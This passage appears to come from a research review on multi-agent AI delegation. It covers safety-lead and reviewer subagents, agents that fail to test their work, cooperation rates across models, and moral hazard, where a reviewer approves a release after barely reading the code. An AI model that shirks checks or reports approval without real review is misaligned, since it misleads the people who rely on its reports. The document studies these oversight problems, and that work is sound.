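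This is a warning about the reviewing subagent, because the reviewers in the experiment could also stop a programmer from finishing a subtask. A check finds every flaw in the illustration, but agents in the experiment often did not test the finished program at all. Across the models, ordinary teams noticed harmful results in only 27 per cent of sepsis runs on average. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own subtask and leaves wider problems to others. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 76 per cent of the safety lead's benefit in the sepsis task, but only 6 per cent of the document's. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own subtasks. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was much weaker in the news task.

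The document resembles a conservative central banker more closely than the safety lead does, because it shifts the balance between two goals. The safety lead ran on the same model as its colleagues and shared their goals, but was responsible for the whole system. Teams with both the document and a safety lead caught about 8 points more sepsis cases than single agents, which the researchers used as their benchmark for balancing safety and cost. Like the banker, these teams were more cautious than the benchmark, and their treatment costs were higher as a result.

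A third task more closely resembled central bank independence. Teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had authority over the other team members. With Claude Opus 4.1, the ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent.

The study did not test time inconsistency. The manager had no earlier plan that it later wanted to abandon, and the researchers did not give it a reason to remove the safety lead. The results suggest that a well-placed subagent can make a team safer, but they are not evidence that the subagent could withstand a manager that wanted to remove it.

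### Whether the subagent follows its instructions

A reviewer does not have to share all of the coordinator's values. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, found that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if their values match almost exactly. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense even if their values differ considerably, as long as the agent is better informed or has better options. A reviewer that would run a project badly may still judge well whether to release the software.

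But the coordinator has to be able to predict what the reviewer will do, and instructions rarely cover everything. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, 71.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated least, at 1.5 per cent. The developer was the best predictor of how cooperative a model was, but cooperation rose from 8 to 57 per cent over several generations of Google's Flash models and fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent over a series of successive smaller models from OpenAI.

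The models also differed in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. An agent that relied on a subagent to keep a promise would therefore need to know which model the subagent was using. OpenAI says Codex can choose a subagent's model if the user does not specify one, so the same instructions could produce different behaviour. Affonso's prompts explained the rules without telling the models how to play, so clear instructions might remove some of these differences.

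A subagent may also put in less effort than its instructions require. A reviewer could approve a release after barely reading the code, and the coordinator would see only the approval. Economists call this moral hazard. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested it with a game in which an agent can check for a danger that threatens another agent. In one version, checking costs the agent 0.10 plus the 0.35 it could have earned from its own work. A successful check is worth 1 to the two agents together, so the team benefits, but the agent that checks benefits only if it receives more than 45 per cent of that value.

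GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely. At every cost tested, it never checked when its share was slightly too small to make checking worthwhile, and always checked when its share was slightly larger than necessary. Fable 5 checked 98 per cent of the time even when it would lose by doing so, although it understood the payoffs. Those results came from games with scripted partners and may not hold in other settings. In the full game, Fable 5 checked 56 per cent of the time when checking was free and only 6 per cent when it cost 0.15.

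Paying for results can help when the subagent belongs to someone else and bears its own costs. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend, and receives a share of the result's value. Suppose only one language model is available, it can reach at most 90 per cent accuracy, and the agent starts work only if its share is above 4 per cent. The principal does best by offering 20 per cent, which leads to 72 per cent accuracy. If the agent received the full value, it would reach about 86 per cent accuracy, but the principal would get nothing.

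### Serving a principal and cooperating with other agents

Even agents that do exactly what their principals want can produce a bad result together. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish problems of control, where an agent does not act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, where agents do not work well together.

Their example has two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a passenger and the beach road 2, but congestion lowers each passenger's payoff by 3 if both cars take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. If both passengers have these preferences, the motorway is better for each passenger whatever the other car does. Each car faithfully serves its own passenger, so both take the motorway and each passenger gets 3. If the cars cooperated and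 one took the beach road, the passengers would get 6 and 2, a higher total.

Now suppose the second passenger prefers the beach road, valuing it at 6 and the motorway at 2. If the car acts on the mistaken assumption that its passenger prefers the motorway, both cars end up there and this passenger gets −1. If it acted on the passenger's actual preferences, it would take the beach road and both passengers would get 6. The problem in this case is control, and solving it also removes the congestion.

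Sourbut and colleagues split each problem into preferences and ability. In simulations of small random games, principals did better as any of these four things improved, and preferences mattered more than ability. The teams in Srinivasan's study had trouble cooperating even though all the agents had the same goals, so giving every subagent the coordinator's goals would not have been enough to solve this.

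A difference between an agent's preferences and its principal's can be useful, though Sourbut and colleagues treat any such difference as a problem because they do not study how principals choose their agents in response to one another. If both passengers prefer the motorway, the second could give the car such a strong dislike of traffic that it takes the beach road. The second passenger would then get 2 instead of 3, so they would not do this without compensation. If the first passenger paid them 2, both would end up with 4. The deal would work only if the first passenger could verify the change and the second could not undo it after taking the money.
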